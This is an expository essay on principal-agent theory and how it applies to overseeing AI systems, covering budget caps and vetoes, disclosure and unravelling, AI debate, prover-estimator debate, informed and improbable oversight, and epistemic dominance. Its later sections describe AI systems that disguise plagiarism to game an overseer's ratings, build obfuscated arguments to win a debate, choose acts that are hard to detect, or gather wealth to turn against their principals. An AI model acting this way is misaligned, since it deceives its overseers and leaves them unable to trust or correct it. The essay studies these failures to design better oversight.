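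Delegation does even better relative to advice when the two parties nearly agree. With a bias of 0.01, her loss is only 0.0001 under full delegation but 0.0033 under the best possible advice, which is 33 times as much. Even a very small conflict makes the manager's statements vague, but it hardly affects the budget he would choose.

As noted earlier, a principal who keeps the last word can't expect to do worse than one who gives it up, as long as consultation is free and the agent behaves the same way in either case. But the manager uses everything he knows when he has control, and has a reason to hide some of it when he only advises.

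### Setting a cap

The owner can do better still by letting the manager spend whatever he likes up to a cap. The cap makes a difference only when he wants to exceed it, which happens when θ is above *c* − *b*, where *c* is the cap. He then spends exactly *c*. The best *c* is therefore the average of θ over those states:

c = (c − b + 1) / 2, which gives c = 1 − b

With a bias of 0.1, the cap is 0.9, and he reaches it when θ is above 0.8. In the 80 per cent of cases where θ is below 0.8, she loses 0.010 as before. Above 0.8, θ averages 0.9, the same as the cap, and her average loss is 0.2²/12, or 0.0033. Her overall average loss is 0.0087.

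| Bias | She decides alone | She takes his advice | He decides freely | He decides up to the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

The cap matters much more when the bias is large than when it is small. With a bias of 0.3, the owner should not let the manager choose the budget freely, but she gains a lot by letting him choose any amount up to 0.7. Giving him a capped choice is better for her than deciding alone whenever the bias is below 0.5. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap is also 0.5 and the manager always spends all of it, so the owner does equally well by setting the budget herself.

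The economist Bengt Holmström posed this problem in 1977 and proved that no other set of permitted budgets does better than a cap in the uniform model. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024), later economists extended the result to many other distributions of the state. With a constant bias, a cap remains the best rule as long as higher states don't become rarer too quickly. If they do, the principal may do better by also forbidding some choices in the middle of the range.

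To benefit from the manager's knowledge, the owner has to commit to the cap and accept choices that she knows are slightly wrong. When he spends 0.6, she can work out that θ was 0.5 and will want to take back the extra 0.1. If he expected her to do so, he would inflate his figures, and the arrangement would turn into cheap talk, with a loss of 0.031.

### The right to overrule

A veto seems a natural safeguard for an owner who doesn't want to give up control. Suppose the manager proposes a budget, and if she rejects it the budget is 0.5. When θ is 0.55, he would like to propose 0.65. But if he proposed what he wanted, she would work out that θ was 0.55 and reject the proposal, because 0.5 is closer. In one equilibrium of this game, the results are as follows:

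| Best budget for her (θ) | Actual budget |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | θ + 0.1, as he wants |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Above 0.8 | θ + 0.1, as he wants |

If the agent proposes 0.9, the principal learns only that θ is between 0.6 and 0.8. The average of that range is 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9, so she has no reason to reject the proposal. She would reject anything between 0.5 and 0.9, so when θ is 0.65 he exaggerates and proposes 0.9. Her average loss is 0.015, which is 50% more than if she had no veto. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict with the agent is extreme.

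The right to overrule also affects how hard the agent works. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An owner who has formal authority but no information can only approve what her manager suggests, so the manager has real authority. More real authority increases his initiative but reduces her control.

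Suppose the owner has an even chance of finding her favorite advertising campaign, which is worth 10 to her. The manager can look for his own favorite, which is worth 8 to her. He finds it with probability *e*, and the effort lowers his payoff by *e*²/2. He gains 1 if they use his favorite and nothing if they use hers or have none.

- If she keeps the right to decide, she will use her own campaign whenever she has found one. His search then matters only half the time, so he sets *e* at 0.5. On average, she gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 7.
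- If she gives him the right to decide, he knows he can use whatever he finds. He sets *e* at 1, and she gets 8.

Giving up the right to overrule him is worth 1 to her, even though she would always have used it to pick something she preferred. If his campaign were worth only 6 to her, she would average 6.5 by keeping the right and 6 by giving it up, so she should keep it.

### An agent who still has to find out

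In the budget example, the manager knew θ from the start. If he has to do research to learn it, he compares the effort with his own benefit and ignores the owner's, so he may do less than she would like. She then has a reason to prefer a manager who doesn't completely agree with her.

In Ball and Gao's model, more effort gives the agent a higher chance of learning the state exactly, and if his research fails he learns nothing. The principal can make him work harder by forbidding the choice he would fall back on if he learnt nothing. An unbiased manager would fall back on a budget of 0.5, which is also the owner's best guess, so forbidding it leaves both of them worse off whenever his research fails.

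Suppose instead that he wants to spend 0.05 too much, so he would choose 0.55 if his research failed. She can forbid every budget above 0.5 and below 0.61. If his research then fails, he will choose 0.5, which is slightly closer to 0.55 than 0.61 is. This is the budget she would have chosen herself, and because he likes it less than 0.55, he has a stronger reason to learn θ. The drawback is that when he does learn θ, he may want a budget she has forbidden.

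Ball and Gao prove that for a range of research costs, the principal does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one. The advantage is small. In their main numerical example, which uses the uniform model, the best bias never exceeds about 0.045. Near the point where the principal benefits most, she gains about 0.0007, which is less than 1 per cent of what she loses by deciding alone. They also find that when research is very costly, she may want to permit a choice that both parties consider too high in every state. The agent will use it only if he learns that the state is very high, and the chance to use it gives him another reason to do the research.

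A difference in beliefs can have a similar effect. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies. Both get a payoff of 1 from the correct policy and 0 from the wrong one. The minister can research which is correct, but doing so reduces his own payoff. Suppose the president is 90 per cent sure that the second policy is correct, and the research would reduce the minister's payoff by 0.2.

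- A minister who is also 90 per cent sure would gain only 0.1 by checking. He doesn't check, and by her beliefs she gets 0.9.
- A minister who thinks the two policies equally likely to be correct would gain 0.5. He checks, and she gets 1.

She should therefore appoint the undecided minister. His research is worth 0.1 by her own beliefs and costs 0.2, so she benefits only because he bears the cost. If she had to compensate him for it, she would do better with the minister who agrees with her.

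In Ilinov and colleagues' full model, the agent also chooses which evidence to gather, and his initial opinion affects that choice. If his opinion differs too much from the principal's, this leads to decisions she dislikes. The best agent for her leans the same way as she does, but less strongly. Ilinov and colleagues prove that she can get the same benefit from an agent whose preferences differ from hers by a suitable amount, and that it doesn't matter whether the agent decides or only recommends.

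### When she doesn't know what the agent wants

These calculations all assume that the principal knows how the agent's aims differ from hers. If she is unsure of the manager's bias, her expected loss from full delegation is the average of *b*². A manager who is equally likely to want 0.3 too much or 0.3 too little is unbiased on average, but delegating to him loses her 0.09, which is more than the 0.083 she would lose by deciding alone. A cap would limit his overspending but not his underspending.

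Herrmann and colleagues ask when a principal who is unsure of both the agent's beliefs and its aims should delegate every decision to it. When the two share the same aims, she needs total trust in the agent's beliefs. When their aims may differ, Herrmann and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. The agent is certain of its own beliefs and aims.
2. For any two options and any event, there is a third option that has the same results as the first if the event happens and the same results as the second if it doesn't.
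3. There are two results, one of which the principal prefers to the other, and for each of them there is an option that guarantees it.
4. If the agent is indifferent between two options, it might choose either.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that a person expects to do at least as well by delegating as by deciding herself, in every possible decision, exactly when the agent meets this condition: for every combination of beliefs and aims she thinks the agent might have, if learning that the agent had that combination would make her prefer option *a* to option *b*, an agent with that combination also prefers *a* to *b*. They describe this as near-perfect alignment.

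The main part of the proof is a decision designed to expose any disagreement:

1. Suppose that if she learnt the agent had a particular combination of beliefs and aims, she would prefer *a*, but an agent with that combination would choose *b*.
2. Offer the agent two new options. They have the results of *a* and *b* if the agent has that combination, and otherwise they both have the same result. By the second assumption, such options exist.
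3. An agent with that combination is certain that it has it, so it chooses the option based on *b*.
4. In every other case the choice makes no difference. Delegating this decision is therefore worse for her than choosing the option based on *a* herself.

A bookmaker exploited the overconfident forecaster in a similar way, with a bet that was called off unless her forecast was exactly 75 per cent.

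The budget example shows why the theorem doesn't rule out ordinary delegation. The owner and the manager disagree about the best budget in every state, but she still gains by letting him set it. Suppose instead that a supplier offers to bill her either for exactly the right amount of advertising or for £100,000 more. She could choose the first option without knowing θ and lose nothing, but the manager would choose the second. This doesn't matter if he will never face this kind of decision.

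The same is true when only beliefs differ. A principal could safely let the overconfident forecaster handle ordinary bets on rain, even though she would have turned down a few of them if she had heard the forecast first.

### A box worth −5, 3 or 8

Herrmann and colleagues also give an example where misaligned aims outweigh better information. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. The principal can open it and receive what is inside, or leave it and receive 0. If she decides alone, she should open it, because she would receive 2 on average. Bob can first look in another box, which shows him one of the two values that this box doesn't contain.

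Bob's aims may differ from hers. When he opens the box, he receives what she does plus a constant. The constant is equally likely to be +4 or −3, and she doesn't know which.

| Values left after Bob has looked | Their average | Bob shares her aims | Bob's constant is +4 | Bob's constant is −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| −5 and 8 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves it |
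| −5 and 3 | −1 | Leaves it | Opens | Leaves it |
| **Her average payoff** | | **2.33** | **2.00** | **1.83** |

Bob's information would be worth 0.33 to her if he shared her aims. Since he doesn't, delegating is worth the average of 2.00 and 1.83, or 1.92, and she should open the box herself. (The total printed for the principal's gains when Bob decides doesn't match the paper's own table of results, but this doesn't change the verdict.)

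The table also shows how much misalignment she could tolerate. If Bob's constant were between −1.5 and +1, he would make the same choices as an aligned Bob, and his different aims would not harm her. This tolerance depends on the decision. If the remaining values could average 0.1 or −0.1, a much smaller constant would change his choices.

### Options that only the agent has

A more capable agent may also be able to do things the principal can't. Herrmann and colleagues call this its reach, meaning the range of decision problems and options available to it. They illustrate it with five boxes:

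| Box | Possible contents, equally likely | Average if opened | Who can face it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Only Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Only Bob |

The principal will face one of the first three boxes at random, and Bob will face one of all five. This time he has the same aims and information as she does, and both leave box 3 closed. On average, she gets 0.67 by herself and 1.90 by delegating, so she gains 1.23 from Bob's wider range of boxes.

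An agent's wider reach can make up for misalignment. If Bob were so keen on opening boxes that he also opened box 3, she would still average 1.57. If every option open to an agent is better for her than her own best option, she gains by delegating even if the agent tries to harm her. But a wider reach can also make misalignment much more damaging. If there were also a sixth box, containing −20, that only Bob could face, an aligned Bob would leave it closed and her average would fall only to 1.58. If Bob opened every box, her average would fall to −2.03, and she should not delegate to him.

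Herrmann and colleagues compare the parties with a net score, where lower is better. The score is the losses a chooser takes plus the gains the chooser misses, minus the gains the chooser makes. An expected payoff is the gains made minus the losses taken, so the net score adds a penalty for missed gains. In the five-box example, this penalty raises Bob's advantage from 1.23 to 1.46. If the principal used the score to decide how much to pay Bob, she might agree to a fee of 1.4, which would leave her with 0.5, less than the 0.67 she would have had without him.

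In another of their examples, the score favours delegating even though hiring the agent would lower the principal's expected payoff. A box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, so the principal would lose $12.50 on average by opening it, and she leaves it closed. Bob can again rule out one value. His utility changes only with the square root of the amount gained or lost, so he sometimes opens the box when she would not. His choices bring her an average of $22.92 before his $50 fee. She would lose by hiring him, even if he charged only when he opened the box. The score favours delegating because it penalises her heavily for the gains she misses by never opening the box. A principal who wants to maximise expected utility should therefore compare expected payoffs rather than scores.

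If similar decisions come up often, the principal can also learn by trial and error whether to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a principal who made this choice repeatedly, using a standard method for learning which of several options gives the best results. She usually settled on the better option when the boxes' contents didn't vary too much. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is less useful when a single bad decision could do great harm.

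### Whether these models apply to far more capable agents

Some researchers now apply principal–agent theory to AI. Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that this theory and the law of agency are robust frameworks for dealing with many of the problems AI agents raise. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar consider systems in which one AI agent assigns tasks to others that have information it lacks. Rauba and colleagues argue that this difference in information is harmless while incentives are fully aligned, but causes losses for the supervising agent if the others have their own goals and are willing to deceive it.

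It is disputed whether the theory gives a good idea of the size of such losses. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses it to criticise Paul Christiano's scenario in which people gradually lose control to AI systems. Hanson points out that economists have studied agency problems in great detail and typically find only modest losses. He compares humanity to a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to manage the kingdom, and argues that it is far from obvious that the child would on average be worse off with more capable advisers. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different has to explain why.

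Economists measure these losses partly by agency rents, which are an agent's gains from advantages such as private information. Suppose a job worth £900,000 to its owner will cost a builder either £400,000 or £600,000. The two costs are equally likely, and only he knows which it will be. If she offers £600,000, he will always accept, and he keeps £200,000 if the job costs £400,000. His rent is therefore £100,000 on average, and he can't get more than this from her offer, however clever he is. She still gains £300,000.

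This limit depends on her knowing everything the builder might do. Suppose he can also use a cheap material that will fail after ten years and lose her £5 million. If she thought the chance of this was 10 per cent, she would expect to lose £200,000 and would turn him down. If the possibility never occurred to her, she would hire him and might lose far more than any rent in the first calculation. Most principal–agent models assume the principal is rational and knows which actions are open to the agent. She can then expect to do at least as well as she would without the agent, because she would otherwise refuse to hire it. Because these models assume she knows all the agent's options, they can't show how likely she is to overlook a disastrous one.

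Hanson has answered that some models do pair a less rational principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that these models don't show huge additional rents. He also argues that only certain kinds of information create rents, such as information about the agent's own ability and effort, and that smarter agents needn't have much more of it. But models with a principal less rational than the agent are rare. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that takes advantage of its customers' mistakes. Economic theory therefore offers little evidence for or against large rents when the principal is far less capable than her agent.

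Christiano replied that his scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents and use them to accumulate wealth and influence. People might become richer in absolute terms while controlling a shrinking share of what happens, and they could become worse off in absolute terms if this led to conflict. An agent that does its job well, saves its pay and later uses it against the principal causes a loss that no calculation of rents includes. In his version of Hanson's example, the young monarch is worse off if a neighbouring king hires much more capable advisers, because competition then forces the child to rely on advisers whose reasoning the child can't follow.

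Critics of Hanson's argument also pointed out that standard models assume someone will enforce the contract. The budget model depends on a similar assumption. Suppose the owner believes the manager's bias is 0.1 and sets a cap of 0.9, but his bias is really 0.5. Her average loss is 0.142, compared with 0.083 if she had decided alone and 0.25 if she had set no cap. Despite her large error about his bias, the cap prevents almost half the loss she would have had without it, but only because he cannot spend more than she allows. A principal who faces a far more capable agent would first have to find out whether she can enforce any limit on it.

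## Closing the gap in knowledge between principal and agent

A cap limited what the manager could spend, but the owner still didn't know what the manager knew. If a principal could learn everything the agent knows about its proposals, she wouldn't need to trust or restrict it. She would learn nothing more about an option's value from seeing the agent propose it, and she could go back to comparing each proposal with her own best option.

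### Treating silence as bad news

Suppose a seller has a surveyor's report that states what his house is worth. The figure is £100,000, £200,000, £300,000, £400,000 or £500,000, each equally likely. He can show the report to buyers or keep it to himself, but he can't forge it. Buyers know he has the report, and they pay whatever they expect the house to be worth.

1. If no seller showed his report, every house would sell for the average, £300,000. Sellers whose houses are worth £400,000 or £500,000 would therefore show theirs.
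2. A house without a report would then be worth £200,000 on average, so a seller whose house is worth £300,000 would show his report too.
3. The average of the remaining two values is £150,000, so a seller whose house is worth £200,000 would also show his.
4. Only the owners of the worst houses stay silent, and buyers correctly offer them £100,000.

Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the result in 1981. If the buyer assumes the worst about anything a seller doesn't show her, she learns the value of every house, even though no seller wants to help her.

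This would also protect the buyer on the estate with the mine shafts. If she knew about the mining maps, she could refuse any house unless the agent showed her that it was sound. An opposed agent would then have to offer her a sound house or sell her nothing, so she wouldn't need to estimate how likely he was to be opposed.

Unravelling stops early if buyers aren't sure that the seller has anything to disclose. Suppose half of all sellers never paid for a survey, and buyers can't tell which ones. Sellers with bad reports can then pretend to have none. Buyers offer about £257,000 for a house without a report. At that price, sellers with reports stay silent if their houses are worth £100,000 or £200,000, and show their reports otherwise. Buyers still pay the right price on average, but someone who buys a £100,000 house overpays by about £157,000.

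A buyer is worse off if she doesn't know what a seller could have disclosed. If she has never heard of mine shafts, she thinks every house on the estate is sound and worth +10 to her. The agent can show her genuine reports on the roof, the wiring and the boiler, and she won't notice that anything is missing. She could ask for everything he knows, but he might give her 10,000 pages, and she would have to find the one that matters.

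Unravelling also requires that an agent with a good option can prove the option is good. This is possible for the partly filled Sudoku but not for the picture with no hidden message. If even an honest agent couldn't prove it, the principal learns nothing from the lack of a proof.

### Informants with opposed interests

If the principal doesn't know what to ask, someone else might. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied this in 1986. Information from a single interested party can be enough if the principal knows what that party wants and what it might be hiding. If she doesn't, competition between informants with sufficiently opposed interests can make up for it.

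Suppose two estate agents are each trying to sell a buyer a different house, and each is paid only if she chooses his. Only one of the houses stands over a mine shaft. The agent selling the other house will show her the map of the mines, even if she had never thought to ask about them.

This works because he knows about the shaft, can prove it and gains by telling her. If both houses stood over shafts, neither agent would want to mention mining, since she would then check both houses. They would also keep quiet if the same developer paid them both to sell flawed houses.

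AI debate is a version of this idea for arguments too long for the principal to check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. For example, one system writes a large change to a company's program and the other looks for faults. The critic claims that a function gives a wrong result. The first system traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, which relies on outside software. The first system cites the manual for that software, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to check which version the company runs.

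If each round of debate halves the part of the argument in dispute, 40 rounds are enough to narrow a trillion steps to one. In theory, a judge with limited computing power can correctly answer the same huge class of questions through debate as through interactive proofs. But this assumes that the honest debater can find any error, however much computing that takes.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

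In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges and debaters and found remedies for several forms of cheating. For example, a debater might make a vague statement and later claim whichever meaning suited it. Their rules for AI debaters therefore let the opponent ask a saved copy of the debater what it meant. The copy doesn't know which point the debate has moved on to, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning.

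They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. One example involves RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but finding them is thought to be beyond any existing computer. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the ranges into smaller ones, almost any range the judge examines will contain no factor.

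The honest debater can present a proof that the quick test is reliable, but its opponent can answer that one of the steps must be wrong, though it can't tell which. The judge sees much the same thing in both cases, with one debater offering a long argument and the other insisting that it contains an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that an error in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. But they could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Eventually it has either a true claim to defend or enough plausible false ones to support its answer. It doesn't need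 to know which claims are false.

The judge could check steps at random. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, she has to check 950 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, so holding a debate would save her little work. If the conclusion could be wrong only when at least 100 steps were wrong, 29 checks would give her the same chance of finding an error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments short enough to search or robust enough that the conclusion holds despite a few mistakes. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

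### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side can win without finding the flaw:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely these claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low.
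4. They repeat this for the chosen claim, until it is small enough for a human to judge.

A prover that says an estimate *p* is too low gains 1 − *p* if the claim is true and loses *p* if it is false. Before the final round, the estimator's next set of estimates replaces the truth in this calculation.

Suppose a dishonest prover divides the range that must contain the smaller factor of RSA-2048 into ten parts and claims that each part is empty. The estimator knows that exactly one claim is false. If it has no idea which, it gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, but no chance that all ten are true. If the prover picks a claim and says that 90 per cent is too low, the prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. These average to zero, so the prover can expect to gain only if it has some idea where the factor is.

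An honest prover whose ten claims are all true can also call an estimate of 90 per cent too low, and it gains 0.1 each time. The possible gains grow from round to round, so an honest prover eventually wins back more than it lost earlier to false estimates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low with only moderately more computing than the prover uses, if each claim has few parts. Each extra part multiplies their bound on the estimator's work by about eight. An honest prover can be sure of a higher reward if it can answer every smaller question that might come up and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only limited doubt about the conclusion.

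Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. The drug would lose its majority support only if at least ten of the 40 were wrong. If each of the 40 has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4 per cent, however the errors are related. But if a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps all being correct, a 0.1 per cent chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

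The protocol rejects a true conclusion if it has no stable argument. This failure is safe, but it may exclude much of what the principal wants to know. In a typical mathematical proof, one wrong step can invalidate the result. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step to favour the honest side. The theorem has also needed correction. A version from July 2026 explains that an earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, which led to an error in the main result.

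### Paying for explanations

A principal with only one agent could reward it for explaining its proposals. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders credits Christiano with a basic version in which the agent's reward is the overseer's rating of its action plus a bonus for how informative its explanation is. Saunders points out that this fails when a good explanation would lower the rating.

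Suppose the system can copy a novel and disguise the copying. The overseer would give a disguised copy 10 if she didn't know about the copying and 0 if she did, and she would give the system's own novel 8. If the system admits to copying and explains how it did so, it earns the full bonus. If it writes its own novel, it can't put most of its small choices into words, so its explanation earns only a fifth of the bonus.

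| What the system does | Rating | Total if the full bonus is 5 | Total if the full bonus is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies and says nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Copies and explains how | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Writes its own novel and explains how | 8 | 9 | 10.4 |

The system hides its copying if the bonus is small, and copies in order to have something to explain if the bonus is large. Writing its own novel beats silent copying only if the full bonus is above 10, and beats copying with an explanation only if the bonus is below 10, so no bonus leads the system to write the original novel the overseer wants.

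Saunders proposes that the overseer rate each action before reading its explanation, using what she learned from all earlier explanations, and give a bonus only for information that is new to her. If the full bonus is 5, the system earns 15 the first time it copies a book and explains how. The overseer then knows the trick, so the next copy gets a rating of 0 and no bonus, and the system does better by writing its own novel. Saunders treats each task as a separate episode, so the system gains nothing by saving a trick for later.

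For this to work, an explanation has to help the overseer recognise a whole class of tricks. If it only identifies the book the system copied, the system can copy another. It is also harder to train a system to explain itself if it gets a high reward for each kind of explanation only once. And the system may learn a trick long before it can explain it, or never be able to explain it. The overseer can reject a harmful proposal after reading a good explanation, and still reward the system for the explanation, but without one she may accept the proposal.

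### Rare checks and large penalties

The principal can also check occasionally and punish the agent for whatever she finds. Suppose a forbidden act gains the agent 1, and she catches it 1 per cent of the time. If she catches it, the agent pays a penalty P instead of keeping its gain. The act is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × P

to the agent, which is negative only if P is above 99. In general, if the gain is *g* and the chance of detection is *d*, the penalty has to exceed g(1 − d)/d. Jeremy Bentham recommended in 1789 that punishments should be larger when they are less certain. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, applies his idea to AI systems that know more than their overseers.

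Suppose the overseer compares each novel with ten books picked at random from a library of a million. She has a one in 100,000 chance of picking the book that the system copied. If copying gains the system 1, a penalty of 100,000 is just enough to deter it. She spends ten minutes on each novel instead of the almost two years it would take to compare it with the whole library.

In practice, penalties have limits. An employer can't usually do much worse to a manager than dismiss him and take what he owns. If the largest possible penalty is 1,000, the overseer has to compare each novel with about 1,000 books, which takes nearly 17 hours.

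A designer can set an AI system's penalty as high as she likes, but it deters the system only if the system takes it into account. Saunders assumes that the agent understands how its reward works. A system that learns only from experience may never receive the penalty. If it copies 1,000 times in training and each copy has a one in 100,000 chance of detection, there is a 99 per cent chance that the overseer never catches it, in which case it will learn that copying is rewarded.

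Penalties don't help if the overseer has no chance of finding the fault, as with a well-encrypted message hidden in a picture. Saunders therefore requires a checking method with a nonzero chance of detecting each forbidden act.

Large penalties also distort the behaviour of honest agents. For example, a system that wants to write about Shakespeare but can't read every earlier book on him might accidentally repeat one. It may therefore write about an obscure blog post instead, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more useful. An agent that thinks it might be breaking a rule also has a reason to choose acts that are hard to detect. False accusations do similar harm. If the overseer wrongly accuses an honest author one time in 100,000, a penalty of 100,000 gives that author an expected loss of 1, the same amount a copier hoped to gain.

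### Knowing at least as much as the agent

If the principal already knew everything the agent knew, it would have nothing to disclose or hide. Christiano tried to define this condition precisely as part of his work on the informed oversight problem. Suppose the house buyer hires a surveyor to evaluate what the estate agent offers. Write E for the buyer's expectations, E₁ for the surveyor's and E₂ for the estate agent's. The surveyor's beliefs epistemically dominate the agent's, from the buyer's viewpoint, if

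E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

for every quantity X with a limited range and every fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. (Christiano restricts Φ to fairly simple facts, partly to avoid paradoxes.) In words, whatever the buyer learns about what the surveyor and the agent believe, she still expects the surveyor's estimate to be right on average.

If the surveyor hasn't seen the mining maps, he expects every house to be worth +4. Suppose the buyer learns that the estate agent, who has seen them, expects a certain house to be worth −50. The left side is then −50 and the right side is still +4, so the condition fails. If the surveyor has the maps too, both sides are −50 for flawed houses and +10 for sound ones.

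If a surveyor's beliefs dominate the agent's, there is no selection effect from the buyer's viewpoint. The agent can choose a house for its hidden faults only if he knows something about them, and the surveyor's estimate already reflects whatever the agent knows. The buyer therefore doesn't have to find out what the agent wants.

Dominance is stricter than total trust because it requires the buyer to adopt the surveyor's exact figure, even after she hears that the agent disagrees. Total trust only requires her to expect at least *t* when she learns that an expert expects at least *t*.

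We can learn an overseer's beliefs by asking, but an AI system may not answer honestly, or may not be built to answer questions at all. Christiano therefore considers every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to a computation. If a chess program gives up a bishop, we might say it believes that the sacrifice leads to a win. If a program prints 1 for a prime number and would have printed 0 otherwise, we might say it knows that the number is prime. An overseer has to dominate all such sets of beliefs.

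No fixed overseer can dominate every possible computation, because there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano lets the overseer's resources grow with the complexity of the computation it oversees. A method of oversight is ascription universal if, given these resources, it dominates every computation. He hopes the overseer would need to be only slightly more powerful than the system it oversees.

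### Better informed from whose viewpoint?

Requiring the overseer to be more accurate about everything would be too strict, because even someone who learns a true fact becomes less accurate about some things. Suppose a die shows a 4. If you learn that it shows at least 4, your probability for a 6 rises from one sixth to one third, although the die doesn't show a 6. A less informed agent can also make a lucky guess. Christiano therefore asks whether the overseer's beliefs are the ones to trust from a given viewpoint.

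This viewpoint can be mistaken. Neither the buyer nor the estate agent who always showed houses with large gardens knew that large gardens were linked to mine shafts. If the surveyor doesn't know it either, the buyer can regard the surveyor's beliefs as dominant and still lose 7.5 on average.

Christiano accepts that the condition can't guarantee a good result, but thinks it is enough to address the worry about advanced AI, which is that we expect something bad to happen. If an AI system proposes a computer with a backdoor, and we believe the overseer would know about any backdoor that worked, the proposal no longer gives us reason to expect the backdoor to work. Someone who searches through many systems may still find one that gets lucky. Christiano argues that the overseer should then dominate the whole search, including the step that selects the system.

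Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked what would happen if X were a number the buyer had just thought of. The surveyor couldn't know it, so the condition would fail even if he were an excellent judge of houses. Christiano conceded that the condition requires the surveyor to know every fact the buyer knows. Dai suggested requiring only that no further fact about anyone's beliefs changes the buyer's mind once she has heard the surveyor's estimate of X.

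Christiano's counterexample to this amounts to a choice between two envelopes. The buyer knows she will receive the left one. The surveyor knows the left one holds £10 and the right one £50, but not which she will get, so he expects her to receive £30. If she learns what he believes about the left envelope, she lowers her estimate of what she will receive to £10. So Dai's version also fails, even though the surveyor knows everything about the envelopes that anyone could tell her.

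Dai also objected to judging an overseer from the viewpoint of someone who knows less than we do. Such a viewpoint could be necessary if the overseer is a large team whose members each see only small pieces of the problem, to protect them from manipulation, because someone who has seen the whole problem will know things that the team doesn't. Dai saw no reason to be reassured by what a less informed person would expect. Christiano replied that you should be fairly happy with an AI system that you would expect to produce good results if you knew little chemistry, even though it might cause a disaster that a chemist would foresee. He regarded the need for such comparisons as a sign that the definition was deficient.

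Dai worried that an overseer might have to work out in full how a trained system functions, which could be as hard as programming it by hand. Christiano answered that the overseer only needs to know what information the system has. A computer can fit a straight line to data much more easily than a person could choose the line by hand, but the line probably doesn't contain any information that the person lacks.

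Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether we can attribute beliefs to a system at all. He had argued earlier that we can't deduce an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour, even if we favour simple explanations, and he thought beliefs posed the same problem. A chess player who gives away his queen may want to win and believe the sacrifice will work, or want to lose and believe it won't. Armstrong concluded that our interpretation determines what the agent believes.

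Christiano requires the overseer to dominate every reasonable interpretation of a system's beliefs, so he doesn't claim that the system has one true set of them. He explained to another reader that arbitrary extra beliefs don't make this harder. If somebody interprets a calculator as having opinions about beauty, the overseer can ignore those opinions, because the calculator has done no computation that would make them accurate. This partly answers Armstrong, but Christiano admits that he can't say exactly which interpretations are reasonable.

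### Inaccessible information

To learn what an AI system knows, the overseer might train it to answer her questions. She can check some answers, such as a prediction of what someone will say next. To predict this well, the system may have to represent what that person is thinking, but the overseer can't check an answer about that. Christiano calls information accessible if we can check it directly, or if the simplest system that gives us checkable answers also gives correct answers about it, and inaccessible otherwise. The figure on your bank statement is accessible, but how much money you really have may not be.

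The overseer wants the system to put what it knows into words, but Christiano worries that it will learn to give whichever answer she will rate most highly. Suppose she can check 80 answers out of 100 and gets four of those checks wrong. An honest system that knows every answer gets 76 marks, while one that gives the answers she will accept gets 80. If she never makes mistakes, both get 80 and she can't tell them apart, even though they may answer the other 20 questions differently.

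Dai thought that even with such a record, there might be an almost 50 per cent chance that a process was truthful only when someone could check it. Christiano asked where that figure came from and argued that the result would probably be catastrophic only if the process was actively working against the people who relied on it.

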